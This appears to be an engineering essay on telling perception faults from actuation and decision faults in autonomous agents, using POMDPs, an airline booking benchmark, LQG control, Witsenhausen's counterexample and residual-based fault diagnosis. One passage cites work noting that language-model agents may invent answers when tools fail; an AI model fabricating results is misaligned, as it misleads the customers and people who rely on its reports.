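# Separating perception failures from action failures in autonomous agents

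## The perception and action loop, and three places where it can fail

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it, without a person directing each step. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and software agents that use large language models to book travel, search databases and fill in forms by calling other programs or operating a screen.

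Such an agent can fail for three different reasons. Under degraded perception, it receives missing, late, noisy or false information about the world, or misreads what it receives. Under degraded actuation, something blocks, weakens, alters or misplaces its intended action before the action takes effect. In a decision error, the agent has adequate information and working means of action but chooses the wrong action. A test that records only success or failure does not distinguish between the three. The distinction matters partly for practical reasons, since a new camera does not fix a jammed gripper. Whether a test can make it depends on how perception and action connect.

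### The loop and its notation

Perception and action form a loop. The agent receives an observation of the world's state, forms a belief about that state, decides on an action and issues a command. The command's effect changes the state, and the next observation reflects the change. Command and effect need separate names because an agent can command a movement that never happens.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot's movements and observations are both unreliable. It sometimes stays put when commanded to go forward, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The model has six parts. *S* is the set of possible states, *A* the set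 of actions and Ω the set of observations. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observing *o* once *a* has led to *s′*. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for taking *a* in *s*.

The agent has no direct access to the state. It keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every state, and revises it after each step:

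$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by *O* weights that prediction by how well the state fits the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues call the component that does this update the state estimator. A second component, the policy π, turns the belief into the next action.

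Perception is degraded when real observations no longer follow the *O* in the agent's model, or when the state estimator mishandles them. A decision error occurs when π picks a poor action from a sound belief. Degraded actuation changes *T*, so that a command has a weak effect, the wrong effect or none at all. However, *T* does not distinguish actuator faults from other causes, because it covers everything that happens between the command and the next state. A slipping wheel and a colleague who pushes the robot down the hall both alter *T*, but only the wheel is an actuator problem.

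If the robot overshoots one turn in ten and *T* includes the overshoot, a good policy allows for it. The problem is more serious when a wheel slips more often than it does in *T*, because the agent uses *T* both to plan and to work out where it is.

A small example from the same paper shows this, though Kaelbling and colleagues use it only to illustrate the belief update. Four squares lie in a row with a wall at each end, and the third square is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal but cannot tell the other squares apart. The command EAST moves the robot east nine times in ten and west otherwise. The robot starts on one of the three other squares, each equally likely. After two EAST commands without seeing the goal, the update gives a probability of 0.736 that the robot is on the fourth square, 0.164 that it is on the second and 0.100 that it is on the first.

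Now suppose that the motor is dead. The robot has not moved, its sensor has twice correctly registered an ordinary square, and the true odds are still one in three for each square where it may be standing. The robot's belief is wrong even though its arithmetic is right. Given that belief, a sound policy would order a move WEST, although the goal lies east of two of the three possible squares. The broken motor caused both the wrong belief and the wrong move, but an observer who checked only the belief would diagnose bad perception, and one who checked only the choice might diagnose bad judgement.

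An agent's information also depends on its actions. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes may learn that the corridor was a dead end. A robot that cannot turn has therefore also lost part of its ability to look around.

### The same loop in software

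A software agent goes through the same loop with different parts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language model agents in a simulated airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and simulated customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. The agent can read and write the airline's database only through 13 tools, six of which can change records. From here on, the running example is a request to change a flight.

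| Stage | Robot in an office corridor | Software agent changing a flight |
|---|---|---|
| State | Where the robot, walls and doors are | Reservations, seats and fares in the airline's database |
| Observation | Camera images, wheel counts | Screenshots, tool results, the customer's messages |
| Belief | Estimated position | What the model has inferred about the booking so far |
| Decision | Which way to turn | Which flight to choose, which tool to use |
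| Command | A signal to the motors | A click, typed text or a tool call |
| Effect | The robot moves | The reservation changes |

Permissions belong among the actuators, because an agent that knows exactly which change to make but isn't allowed to make it is in much the same position as a robot with a locked wheel. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting language models to outside programs, allows a server to list only the tools the caller is authorized to use. It also recommends keeping a human in the loop who can deny any call.

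The belief row hides a difference in how agents are built. Kaelbling and colleagues' agent has a state estimator and a policy that an engineer can inspect separately. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also describes tool use by language models as a POMDP, but its policy is a single model that takes the whole history of observations and actions as its prompt. The same network reads a fare rule and decides what to do about it. If the agent books a ticket against the rule, it may have misread the rule, which counts as degraded perception, or read it correctly and ignored it, which is a decision error. There is no boundary between components where an engineer could check which happened. Clicks raise a similar difficulty at the other end of the loop, since a click that lands beside the right button could reflect a misread screen or a misplaced action.

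### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study the dependability of computing systems give separate meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which everyday English uses almost interchangeably. The standard definitions come from a 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

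Suppose the airline's server keeps a temporary copy of the timetable and nobody refreshes it. The outdated copy is the fault. When the agent reads it, the outdated departure time in the agent's working text is an error. The failure occurs when the customer holds a ticket for a flight she did not want. If she picks another flight, the wrong time does no harm and no failure occurs.

A failure is often obvious, but somebody has to judge what caused it (hence "adjudged"), and the answer depends on where that person draws the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues describe how one component's failure reaches the next component as an external fault. The neglected timetable is outside the system for someone testing only the language model, but inside it for the airline, which runs both the model and the server.

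They also separate signaled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignaled ones. In plainer words, a loud fault produces a warning such as an error message, while a silent fault looks like normal operation. (They use "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers no service at all.) Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool that fails in use returns a result marked as an error, with an explanation. The specification's example is a departure date in the past. The agent can read the message, correct the date and try again.

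However, a fault can be obvious to an engineer reading the logs but invisible to the agent that has to cope with it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page for developers, the model sees tool errors but never protocol errors, such as those caused by a malformed request. The specification does allow the connecting software to pass protocol errors on to the model.

Silent faults are common in ordinary software. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research databases with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong name for a search filter. Eleven mishandled at least one mistake without warning. Ten ignored a misnamed filter, returned a success code and gave the count for the unfiltered search, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Nothing in such a reply shows that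 it is wrong, and an agent can pass the error on just as silently. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) notes that people downstream can recover if an agent honestly reports that the data is unavailable, but not if it invents an answer.

### One booking, four failures

A customer asks the agent to move her from a morning flight to an afternoon one. Her fare allows the change. Flight 380 leaves at 15:30 and has seats, so it is the right choice. Flight 214 used to leave at 14:00, but the airline has moved it to 21:00.

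In one version of events, the agent searches the timetable and gets the stale record, which still lists flight 214 at 14:00. It books flight 214, and the booking goes through without an error. The choice is reasonable given that record, so the failure is one of perception. If the stale record had instead listed a free seat that another passenger had since taken, the server might have rejected the booking. The log would then show a refusal, but the cause would still be out-of-date information.

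In another version, the timetable is correct and the agent chooses flight 380 and issues the right call, but the server refuses the update because the agent's account may not alter tickets. This is degraded actuation, and the refusal makes it easy to notice. But a refusal alone is weak evidence of an actuation failure. τ-bench returns an error when the agent tries to pay with a method that is not in the customer's profile, and in that case the system is correctly rejecting a bad command. Yao and colleagues also include a customer whose basic economy ticket the airline's rules do not allow the agent to change, so the agent should decline and offer to cancel and rebook.

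The agent may also have correct data and working tools but make the wrong choice, such as booking flight 214 when it can see that the flight departs at 21:00. Like other kinds of error, a decision error may produce no error message. In τ-bench, for example, the airline's baggage allowance varies by customer, but the booking tool does not check the number of paid bags the agent enters.

The last failure is an update that silently does nothing. The agent chooses flight 380 and sends the right call, and the server reports success, but the reservation doesn't change. The agent then tells the customer that she is on the 15:30 flight.

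This last failure, the silent no-op, is a failure of both action and perception. Something blocked the intended action before it took effect, which is degraded actuation, and the agent received false information about the state of the world, which is degraded perception. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call by the action, the response the agent receives, and the true state of the world before and after. An effect channel carries what happened on the server, and a response channel carries what the agent is told about it. When the response accurately reports the change of state, the two channels agree and the agent can trust what it reads. In the silent no-op, the response reports a change of state that did not happen.

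Changing one channel at a time gives the neighbouring cases. If the response is accurate but the effect is still missing, the result is the refused update. If the effect happens but the response is lost, the result is what Mansoor and colleagues call a timeout after dispatch. The customer is on flight 380, but the agent sees an error, and if it tries again it may make the change, or charge for it, twice. A silent no-op therefore occurs only when the write fails and the response does not reveal the failure. Repairing the write gets the customer onto her flight, while repairing the response only lets the agent find out that she is not on it, although that may be enough if a second attempt works or a human can step in.

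Reading the reservation again after changing it is an obvious precaution, and it helps. But many large databases take time to spread an update across their copies, so a read straight after a successful change can return the old record. The correct update then looks to the agent like a silent no-op.

Physical plants can fail in the same way. In the best-known case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve opened as designed when pressure rose and then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. Pressurised water reactors of this type later received an acoustic monitor on the pipe below the valve, which, according to the US Nuclear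 Regulatory Commission's *Issue 125*, lets operators verify that the valve has closed. The monitor addresses the perception failure but does not prevent the valve from sticking.

Decisions also contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The Commission found that the operators did not heed other indications of the open valve, and that they cut the emergency flow of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. It concluded that without that cut, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Actuation, perception and decision could each fairly be called the cause, but naming only one leaves out something an engineer would want to fix.

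Researchers who sort faults by their place in the loop face the same kind of choice, and it can affect their results. Zhou and colleagues divide 22 disturbances among observation, action, reward and transition. They classify misleading tool descriptions as reward disturbances because the descriptions bear on which tool is the better choice, though they note that the agent encounters them as part of its observations. They report that observation disturbances lower accuracy by less than 5% and reward-relevant ones by roughly 40%. Under this report's definitions, a misleading description is false information and so counts as degraded perception. If misleading descriptions were classified that way, perception would no longer appear to be the part of the loop that matters least.

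Scoring on τ-bench does not distinguish where in the loop an attempt failed. An attempt earns 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent has told the customer everything required, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues present the database comparison as an objective measurement of the agent's decision making. That is a fair description within their simulation, where every tool is a deterministic function and stale records and lost updates do not occur unless someone adds them. In a live reservation system, records can be stale and updates can be lost, so the same score would mix bad decisions with bad data and blocked actions.

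The task and the scoring rule are both still in use. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) lists changing an existing flight booking as a sample goal for its new benchmark. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and counts an attempt as successful only if the final database exactly matches the expected one. By that rule, the stale record, the refused update, the wrong choice and the silent no-op all score zero, and the customer doesn't get the 15:30 flight in any of them.

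## Why estimation and control can be costed separately in one special case

Splitting a score such as τ-bench's into a perception part and an action part would require a guarantee that the two parts do not affect each other. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems by feedback, has such a guarantee, called the separation principle, for one narrow family of problems. Even within that family, the guarantee covers less than it first appears to.

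### The separation principle

In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, plus a random disturbance. The sensor reading is a linear function of the state, plus noise. The cost is quadratic, meaning it is the sum of squared deviations from a target and squared effort. When the noise is Gaussian (bell-curve), this is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem.

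Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) derive the best controller, which has two parts. An estimator computes the expected state from all the readings so far, independently of the control problem. A regulator then treats that estimate as the actual state. The regulator's gain, meaning how strongly it responds to a given deviation, is the same as it would be with perfect sensors. The estimator is a Kalman filter, which corrects a running prediction with each new reading, and its gain does not depend on the actuators or the cost function. One team could therefore design the state estimator and another the policy without consulting each other.

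*Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) distinguishes separation from certainty equivalence. Separation holds if the best command depends on the data only through the expected state. Certainty equivalence also requires that the rule for turning the expected state into a command be the one that would be best with no uncertainty. The LQG problem has both properties.

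Separation can be proved without assuming Gaussian noise. Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal prove it from linearity and quadratic cost alone, and add Gaussian noise only at the end, to make the estimate easy to compute. The proof is harder in continuous time. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) points out that early proofs often overlooked how a nonlinear control law makes the signals non-Gaussian.

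The proof does require that commands not affect the estimation error. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) calls this the quality of estimation lemma, and the Montréal notes prove it by comparing two copies of the system. Both copies receive the same disturbances and sensor noise, but only one receives commands. Because the system is linear, the commands shift the state by an amount that the controller can calculate exactly and subtract, which leaves the same uncertainty in both copies.

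### Splitting the cost

The split is easiest to see with a single number *x*, such as a robot's distance from the line it should follow:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

Here *u* is the command and *b* is the actuator's gain (not the belief *b* of the previous section). The disturbance *w* has variance *W*, and the noise *v* in the reading *y* has variance *V*. An uncorrected deviation persists if the coefficient *a* is 1, grows if *a* is larger and fades if *a* is between 0 and 1. The controller minimises the long-run average of the cost per step, *qx*² + *ru*².

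Suppose first that the controller can see *x*. The expected future cost is then a constant plus *Px*², where *P* solves

$$P = q + a^2P - \frac{a^2b^2P^2}{r+b^2P}$$

and the best command is *u* = *Kx*, with *K* = −*abP*/(*r* + *b*²*P*). Completing the square gives an identity that holds for any command, good or bad:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[q x_t^2 + r u_t^2 + P x_{t+1}^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[P x_t^2\right] + PW + (r+b^2P)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(u_t-Kx_t)^2\right]$$

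Over a long run the *Px*² terms on the two sides cancel, except at the very beginning and end. The average cost is therefore *PW* plus a penalty for every departure of the command from *Kx*. A controller that sees only noisy readings cannot issue *Kx* exactly. The best it can do is to apply *K* to its estimate, and its average squared departure is then *K*²Σ, where Σ is the variance of the estimation error. This gives

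$$J = \underbrace{PW}_{\text{full information}} + \underbrace{\tilde P\,\Sigma}_{\text{estimation}}, \qquad \tilde P = (r+b^2P)K^2 = a^2P + q - P$$

The first term is the cost that remains even when the controller has access to the exact state. The second is the added cost of having to estimate the state. The last step uses the lemma about estimation error, because if commands could change Σ, a controller might do better by departing from *K* times its estimate now to get a more accurate estimate later.

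### One total, two causes

With *a*, both cost weights and both noise variances equal to 1, the equation for *P* becomes *P*² = *P* + 1/*b*². If *b* is also 1, *P* is 1.618. The Kalman filter's error variance converges to the positive solution of Σ = (Σ + *W*)*V*/(Σ + *W* + *V*), which is 0.618. The weight on Σ is exactly 1, so the healthy system's cost per step is 1.618 + 0.618 = 2.236.

Halving the actuator's gain and giving the controller the new value raises *P* to 2.562 and the cost to 3.180. If the actuator is healthy but the variance of the sensor noise rises from 1 to 4, Σ rises to 1.562 and the cost is again 3.180. The costs match because of the numbers chosen. Halving the gain quadruples the control cost of moving *x* by a given distance, and this enters the control equation much as a fourfold noise variance enters the filter's.

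| Condition | Cost with noisy readings | Cost with *x* known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.236 | 1.618 | 0.618 |
| Actuator gain halved | 3.180 | 2.562 | 0.618 |
| Sensor noise variance 4 | 3.180 | 1.618 | 1.562 |
| Both faults | 4.123 | 2.562 | 1.562 |

An evaluator who records only the total cost cannot tell the second row from the third. Giving the controller the true state distinguishes them, because the cost then falls to 2.562 with the weak actuator and to 1.618 with the noisy sensor. (Engineers can often diagnose such faults from the measurements alone.) The effects of the two faults also add exactly, since each raises the healthy system's cost by 0.944 and together they raise it by 1.887.

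All of this assumes that the controller's model accounts for the weakened actuator. If the model still sets *b* to 1, the cost is 3.374 with noisy readings and 2.645 with *x* known. The difference grows from 0.618 to 0.730, although the sensor is as good as before. The Kalman filter predicts each movement from the command, so a weaker movement than predicted adds error to the estimate. The robot with the dead motor is a more severe case of the same problem. An evaluator who measured perception by supplying the true state would attribute some of the actuator's damage to the sensor.

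### Additivity depends on the coefficient of x

The LQG cost always splits into a full-information term and an estimation term. It does not follow that the costs of two faults add. The weight on the estimation error is *a*²*P* + *q* − *P*, and *P* depends on the actuator. When *a* is 1 the two *P* terms cancel and the weight is just *q*, whatever the state of the actuator. For any other *a* between 0 and 1 or above 1, a weak actuator also changes the price of a poor estimate. With *q* = *W* = 1, the interaction (the part of the effect that appears only when both faults are present) is

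$$(a^2-1)\,\Delta P\,\Delta\Sigma$$

where Δ*P* is the rise in *P* from the actuator fault and ΔΣ the rise in error variance from the sensor fault. Running the same two faults with other values of *a* gives:

| *a* | Healthy | Either fault alone | Both faults | Both, if costs simply added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.663 | 1.997 | 2.231 | 2.331 |
| 1.0 | 2.236 | 3.180 | 4.123 | 4.123 |
| 1.2 | 3.182 | 5.580 | 9.032 | 7.978 |

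When deviations grow by themselves, an estimation error leaves more to correct later, and a weak actuator makes every correction take more effort. When deviations fade, some errors disappear before the controller has to correct them. Exact additivity therefore holds for only one value of *a*, and few real machines have that value. A robot with momentum falls outside this simple case because its next position depends on its velocity as well as its current position.

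Because the two faults interact, the share of the added cost attributed to each depends on which is repaired first. At *a* = 1.2, the faults together add 5.851 to the healthy cost. Repairing the sensor first removes 3.453 of that, or 59%, while repairing it after the actuator removes 2.398, or 41%. The same percentages apply to the actuator, so two teams that each tested only their own repair on the broken system could both correctly find that it removes 59% of the added cost.

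### Actions that change what can be learned

So far the controller has been unable to affect the quality of its estimate, at least when its model is right, but in most real problems it can, as when a robot turns its camera or a booking agent rereads a reservation. A command then changes both the state and how well the controller can estimate it, which control theorists have called the dual effect since Feldbaum's work around 1960. According to lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal, a controller may need to accept a higher cost in the short term to reach a region where the estimator works better.

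*Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies a small departure from LQG in which the command also affects the sensor's sensitivity. In the simplest version, the reading is *y* = *ux* + *v*, so when the command *u* is zero, the sensor returns only noise. If the initial estimate of the state *x* is zero, a certainty-equivalent controller commands zero. The reading then contains no information about the state, so the estimate and the command both stay at zero while disturbances move the real state away from zero.

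The fault in this system lies in its policy, which never gives up anything to get more information. In the terms used here, that is closer to a decision error, though the agent did lack information it could have had. The sensor works as designed, and the estimate is the best one possible from the data. An evaluator might still record a perception failure, because supplying the true state would fix the system.

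Sattar and colleagues also find a case where the standard command removes all information about the state from the sensor's reading. If the sensor noise is low enough, that command is a local maximum of the cost, and the two best commands lie on either side of it. In numerical tests, however, the standard controller was still optimal when its command was far from the one that removes this information. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) reports the same range of outcomes and concludes that designs based on separation are not generally reliable for such systems.

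For systems with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and possibly nonlinear sensors, certainty equivalence holds if there is no dual effect, meaning that past commands have no influence on the variance of the estimation error. But certainty equivalence can also hold for all cost weights when there is a dual effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse published an influential theorem in 1974 that ruled this out, but Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in that half of the proof.

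The counterexample has a sensor that reports nothing at odd steps and only the sign of *x* at even ones. At step 1 the controller's best estimate is zero, so the certainty-equivalent command is zero. The command affects how informative the measurement at step 2 will be, because a large push in either direction would make the sign predictable. The measurement is most informative when both signs are equally likely, and a zero command makes them so. So the best command for control also happens to be the best for estimation.

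Derpich and Yüksel weaken the old condition by requiring that commands leave the estimation error unchanged only within some set of policies that includes the optimal and the certainty-equivalent ones. In their example, a sensor is exact while the state stays within a range and noisy outside it. Separation holds for the optimal controller because it always keeps the state within that range, even though strong enough commands would push the state outside it and make the measurements noisy.

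In that example, a jammed actuator could let the state drift out of the range, making the readings noisy even though the sensor was undamaged. A separation that holds for a healthy system under good control may therefore not hold under the fault that an evaluator wants to study.

Separation can also hold despite a dual effect in networked systems, where sensors and controllers communicate over imperfect channels. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) proves separation for one design problem with a dual effect. *Optimal Local and Remote Controls of Multiple Systems with Multiplicative Noises* (2020) proves it for a problem in which the controls enter the error variance. A dual effect is therefore a reason to suspect that separation fails, but it is not proof, so separation has to be checked for each problem.

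### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Separation can also fail when every equation is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Many had conjectured that no nonlinear controller could outperform the best linear one under those conditions. In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, Witsenhausen (1968) observed that the existing proof covered only a single controller with perfect memory, and showed that the conjecture is false without this restriction.

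His problem has two controllers and two steps. The first controller observes the initial state *x*₀, which has standard deviation σ, and moves it to *x*₁ at a cost of *k*² times the squared distance. The second observes only *x*₁ plus noise of variance 1 and has to match *x*₁, at a cost equal to its squared error. It does not observe *x*₀ or the first controller's action. If the second controller observed *x*₁ without noise, the first should do nothing, and the total cost would be zero.

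With noise, the first controller can help the second by moving the state to a place that is easy to recognise. The classical example has σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2. Three possible rules for the first controller, each paired with the best response from the second, cost as follows:

| Rule for the first controller | Cost of moving | Cost of estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the state by 0.958 | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
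| Multiply the state by 0.042 | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Move it to +5 or −5, keeping its sign | 0.404 | under 0.001 | 0.404 |

The first two rules are tied for the best linear rule. The third, which is nonlinear, has less than half their cost, because noise of variance 1 almost never makes +5 look like −5. The action also conveys information about where the state is. Grover, Wagner and Sahai (2013), in *Information embedding and the triple role of control*, attribute the failure of separation to this second use of the action, which makes the modified state easier to estimate.

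All three rows use the same sensor, yet estimation error accounts for more than 99% of the cost in the first, about 4% in the second and almost none in the third. The first two rows also have the same total cost. A "perception share" computed from these costs would therefore reflect the policy at least as much as the sensor.

*Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* (Bansal and Basar, 1987) showed that, for a family of problems with two controllers, linear rules are optimal whenever the cost has no term multiplying one controller's decision by the other's. Witsenhausen's cost does have such a term, because the second controller has to match a state that the first has moved.

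Until 2026, no one knew exactly when linear rules are optimal in Witsenhausen's own problem. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved that they are optimal for every positive *k* when σ is at most ½. For larger σ, they are optimal only if *k*, which sets the penalty on moving the state, is large enough. At σ = 5, the threshold from their formula is about 1.98, far above the classical *k* of 0.2. Below the threshold, every optimal rule for the first controller is nonlinear and too irregular to match exactly with any function from a broad well-behaved class that includes everything built from polynomials.

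An optimal solution can be linear without being separable, though. Even where Lu and Li's linear solution is optimal, the first controller shrinks the state a little, which it would have no reason to do if the second controller could observe the state perfectly. Its action is partly meant to make the state easier for the second controller to estimate. Something similar could happen between two software agents that write to the same database but do not share their logs.

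### Reporting a share of failure

Evaluators who attribute a percentage of failure to perception need to specify what total it is a share of. In the additive example with both faults, the estimation term is 1.562 of the total cost of 4.123, or 38%. That figure compares the faulty sensor with perfect sight, but even a healthy sensor is noisy. The sensor fault accounts for exactly 50% of the increase in cost over the healthy system. This comparison with a working sensor is usually the one that matters to someone deciding whether to replace the faulty one.

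Pass-or-fail scoring can create an interaction between faults even when their underlying costs are additive. Suppose that a test fails any system whose average cost exceeds 4. In the additive example, each fault alone gives a cost of 3.180 and passes, while the two together give 4.123 and fail. Repairing either the sensor or the actuator removes the whole failure, so perception and actuation each have a 100% share of it. Benchmarks such as τ-bench score each attempt as pass or fail, so their failure rates need not add up even if the underlying costs do.

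A single percentage is therefore reliable only where someone has shown that the effects add on the scale being reported. Otherwise the evaluator needs at least four results, covering the agent with no faults, with each fault alone, and with both together. The evaluator should also state which policy the agent followed and whether it knew about the faults, since either can change the results. Researchers can run the same four-way comparison on AI agents, but they have to measure the interaction because nobody has an equation like the one for *J* from which to derive it.

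## How engineers tell a sensor fault from an actuator fault

A four-way comparison only works if the experimenter knows which fault is present. When a machine fails in use, engineers have to work out the fault from the commands the controller issued and the readings that came back. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection (whether something has gone wrong), isolation (which component is at fault) and estimation (how severe the fault is). Isolation is sometimes impossible, even with a perfect model and no noise.

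### Residuals and thresholds

The usual model adds an unknown error at each end of the loop:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,[u(t) + f_a(t)], \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + f_s(t)$$

The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* describe the healthy machine, *f*ₐ is the actuator fault and *f*ₛ is the sensor fault. Both faults are zero when everything works. This form even covers a sensor stuck at zero. In that case *f*ₛ equals minus the true value, as Chen (1995) points out in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*.

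Take a cart on a straight track that moves by exactly the commanded distance at each step, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*). One sensor measures its position. Given a reading and a command, the model predicts the next reading, and the residual is the difference between the actual reading and that prediction:

$$r(t) = y(t+1) - y(t) - u(t)$$

For a healthy cart, this residual is zero whatever the commands. According to the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (Varga, 2018), a designer can always remove the effect of known commands from a residual in this way. Unknown disturbances are harder to remove. A sloping floor pushes the cart just as a faulty motor would, so a residual that doesn't respond to slopes won't respond to the motor fault either.

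Sensor noise keeps the residual from being exactly zero, so engineers raise an alarm only when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. Suppose each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the motor starts adding 0.1 m to every step. The noise in a single residual has a standard deviation of 0.14 m, which hides the fault. Averaging the residuals over ten steps cancels the noise in all but the first and last readings. The average still contains the full 0.1 m error, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.014 m.

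Averaging does not help with every fault. If the sensor suddenly gains a constant offset of 0.1 m, the residual is 0.1 for one step and zero from then on, although the offset remains. A controller that steers the cart towards a reading of zero will leave it 0.1 m from the target, with nothing unusual in the later readings. Chen found a similar effect in a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a moving cart. A lasting fault in one of its three sensors produced a residual that soon faded, and no choice of gain for a full-order observer could prevent this. Chen therefore calls a fault strongly detectable only if its effect on the residual lasts.

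### One log, two explanations

Now let the controller command *u* = −0.5*y*, which moves the cart back by half its measured distance from the target at zero. One possible fault is an extra push that moves the cart an additional 0.1 m at every step. Another is a drifting sensor, where the cart moves as commanded but the error in the reading grows by 0.1 m per step.

| Step | Reading (m) | Command (m) | True position with extra push (m) | True position with drifting sensor (m) |
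|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.050 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.150 | −0.075 | 0.150 | −0.050 |
| 3 | 0.175 | −0.088 | 0.175 | −0.125 |
| 100 | 0.200 | −0.100 | 0.200 | −9.800 |

The push and the drift produce the same readings and commands at every step, and the residual is always 0.1, but the cart ends up in very different places. With the push, it settles 0.2 m from the target, where each correction of 0.1 m cancels the push. With the drift, the controller keeps correcting a movement that is not happening, and after 100 steps the cart is 9.8 m from the target and still moving away.

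No cleverer analysis of the log would help. If *p*(*t*) is the extra push and *s*(*t*) the sensor error, then

$$r(t) = p(t) + s(t+1) - s(t)$$

Each step gives one equation with two unknowns, the push and the sensor error, so any sequence of pushes has a matching sequence of sensor errors that gives exactly the same residuals. An engineer who knows that this type of sensor never drifts could still reach a diagnosis, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the log.

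Whether a fault counts as a sensor fault or an actuator fault depends partly on how engineers write the model. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) represents sensor faults as faults of an imaginary actuator, so that one mathematical form covers both. Engineers may still be able to tell the two apart, because the imaginary actuator can affect the readings differently from the real ones.

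### Adding a second sensor

A second, independent position sensor distinguishes the push from the drift. After 100 steps, both sensors read 0.2 m with the push, but with the drift the original sensor reads 0.2 m and the new one reads −9.8 m.

A disagreement between the sensors shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. To find out, the engineer can also check each sensor against the commands, which gives three residuals:

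| Fault | Sensor 1 against commands | Sensor 2 against commands | Sensor 1 against sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra push | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Sensor 1 drifts | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Sensor 2 drifts | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Engineers call a set of residuals structured if each fault sets off a different pattern of alarms, so that the pattern identifies the fault. Chen describes two common designs. In a dedicated set, each residual reacts to only one fault. This lets engineers identify several simultaneous faults, but the set is hard to design and usually leaves no freedom to make the residuals robust to model errors. In a generalised set, like the one in the table, each residual reacts to every fault except one.

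A generalised set is more practical, but it relies on faults occurring one at a time. If both cart sensors drifted by 0.1 m per step, the pattern would be the same as for an extra push. Two counters on the same wheel can both go wrong this way when the wheel slips, so adding a second device does not necessarily add an independent sensor.

### Observers that leave something out

Most machines have states that no sensor measures directly, so engineers often compute residuals with an observer. An observer runs a model alongside the machine and corrects it with each new reading, as a Kalman filter does. In a bank of observers, each uses different signals. For instance, a fault in sensor 1 cannot affect the residual of an observer that does not use that sensor.

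Chen shows that engineers can always separate faults in different sensors this way if they only have to consider sensor faults. They cannot always separate faults in different actuators. For example, two motors that push the cart in the same direction affect its position identically, so adding more position sensors does not help engineers tell which motor has failed.

Engineers can separate sensor faults from actuator faults with an unknown-input observer, which estimates the state without knowing some of the inputs. Chen and Saif (2008), in *Fault Class Isolation in Linear Systems with Unknown Inputs*, combine it with an ordinary observer. The ordinary observer uses the commands, and its residual reacts to any fault. The unknown-input observer does not use the commands, so actuator faults leave its residual unchanged. The fault is therefore in a sensor if both residuals rise, and in an actuator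 if only the ordinary observer's residual rises.

Chen and Saif tried this on a simulated inverted pendulum with one motor and sensors for the cart's position, the rod's angle and the cart's speed. A growing error in the motor's force raised only the ordinary residual, while the same growing error in the position sensor raised both residuals. The diagnosis was right both times, even though they had designed the observers for a linear approximation of the pendulum and tested them on the nonlinear one.

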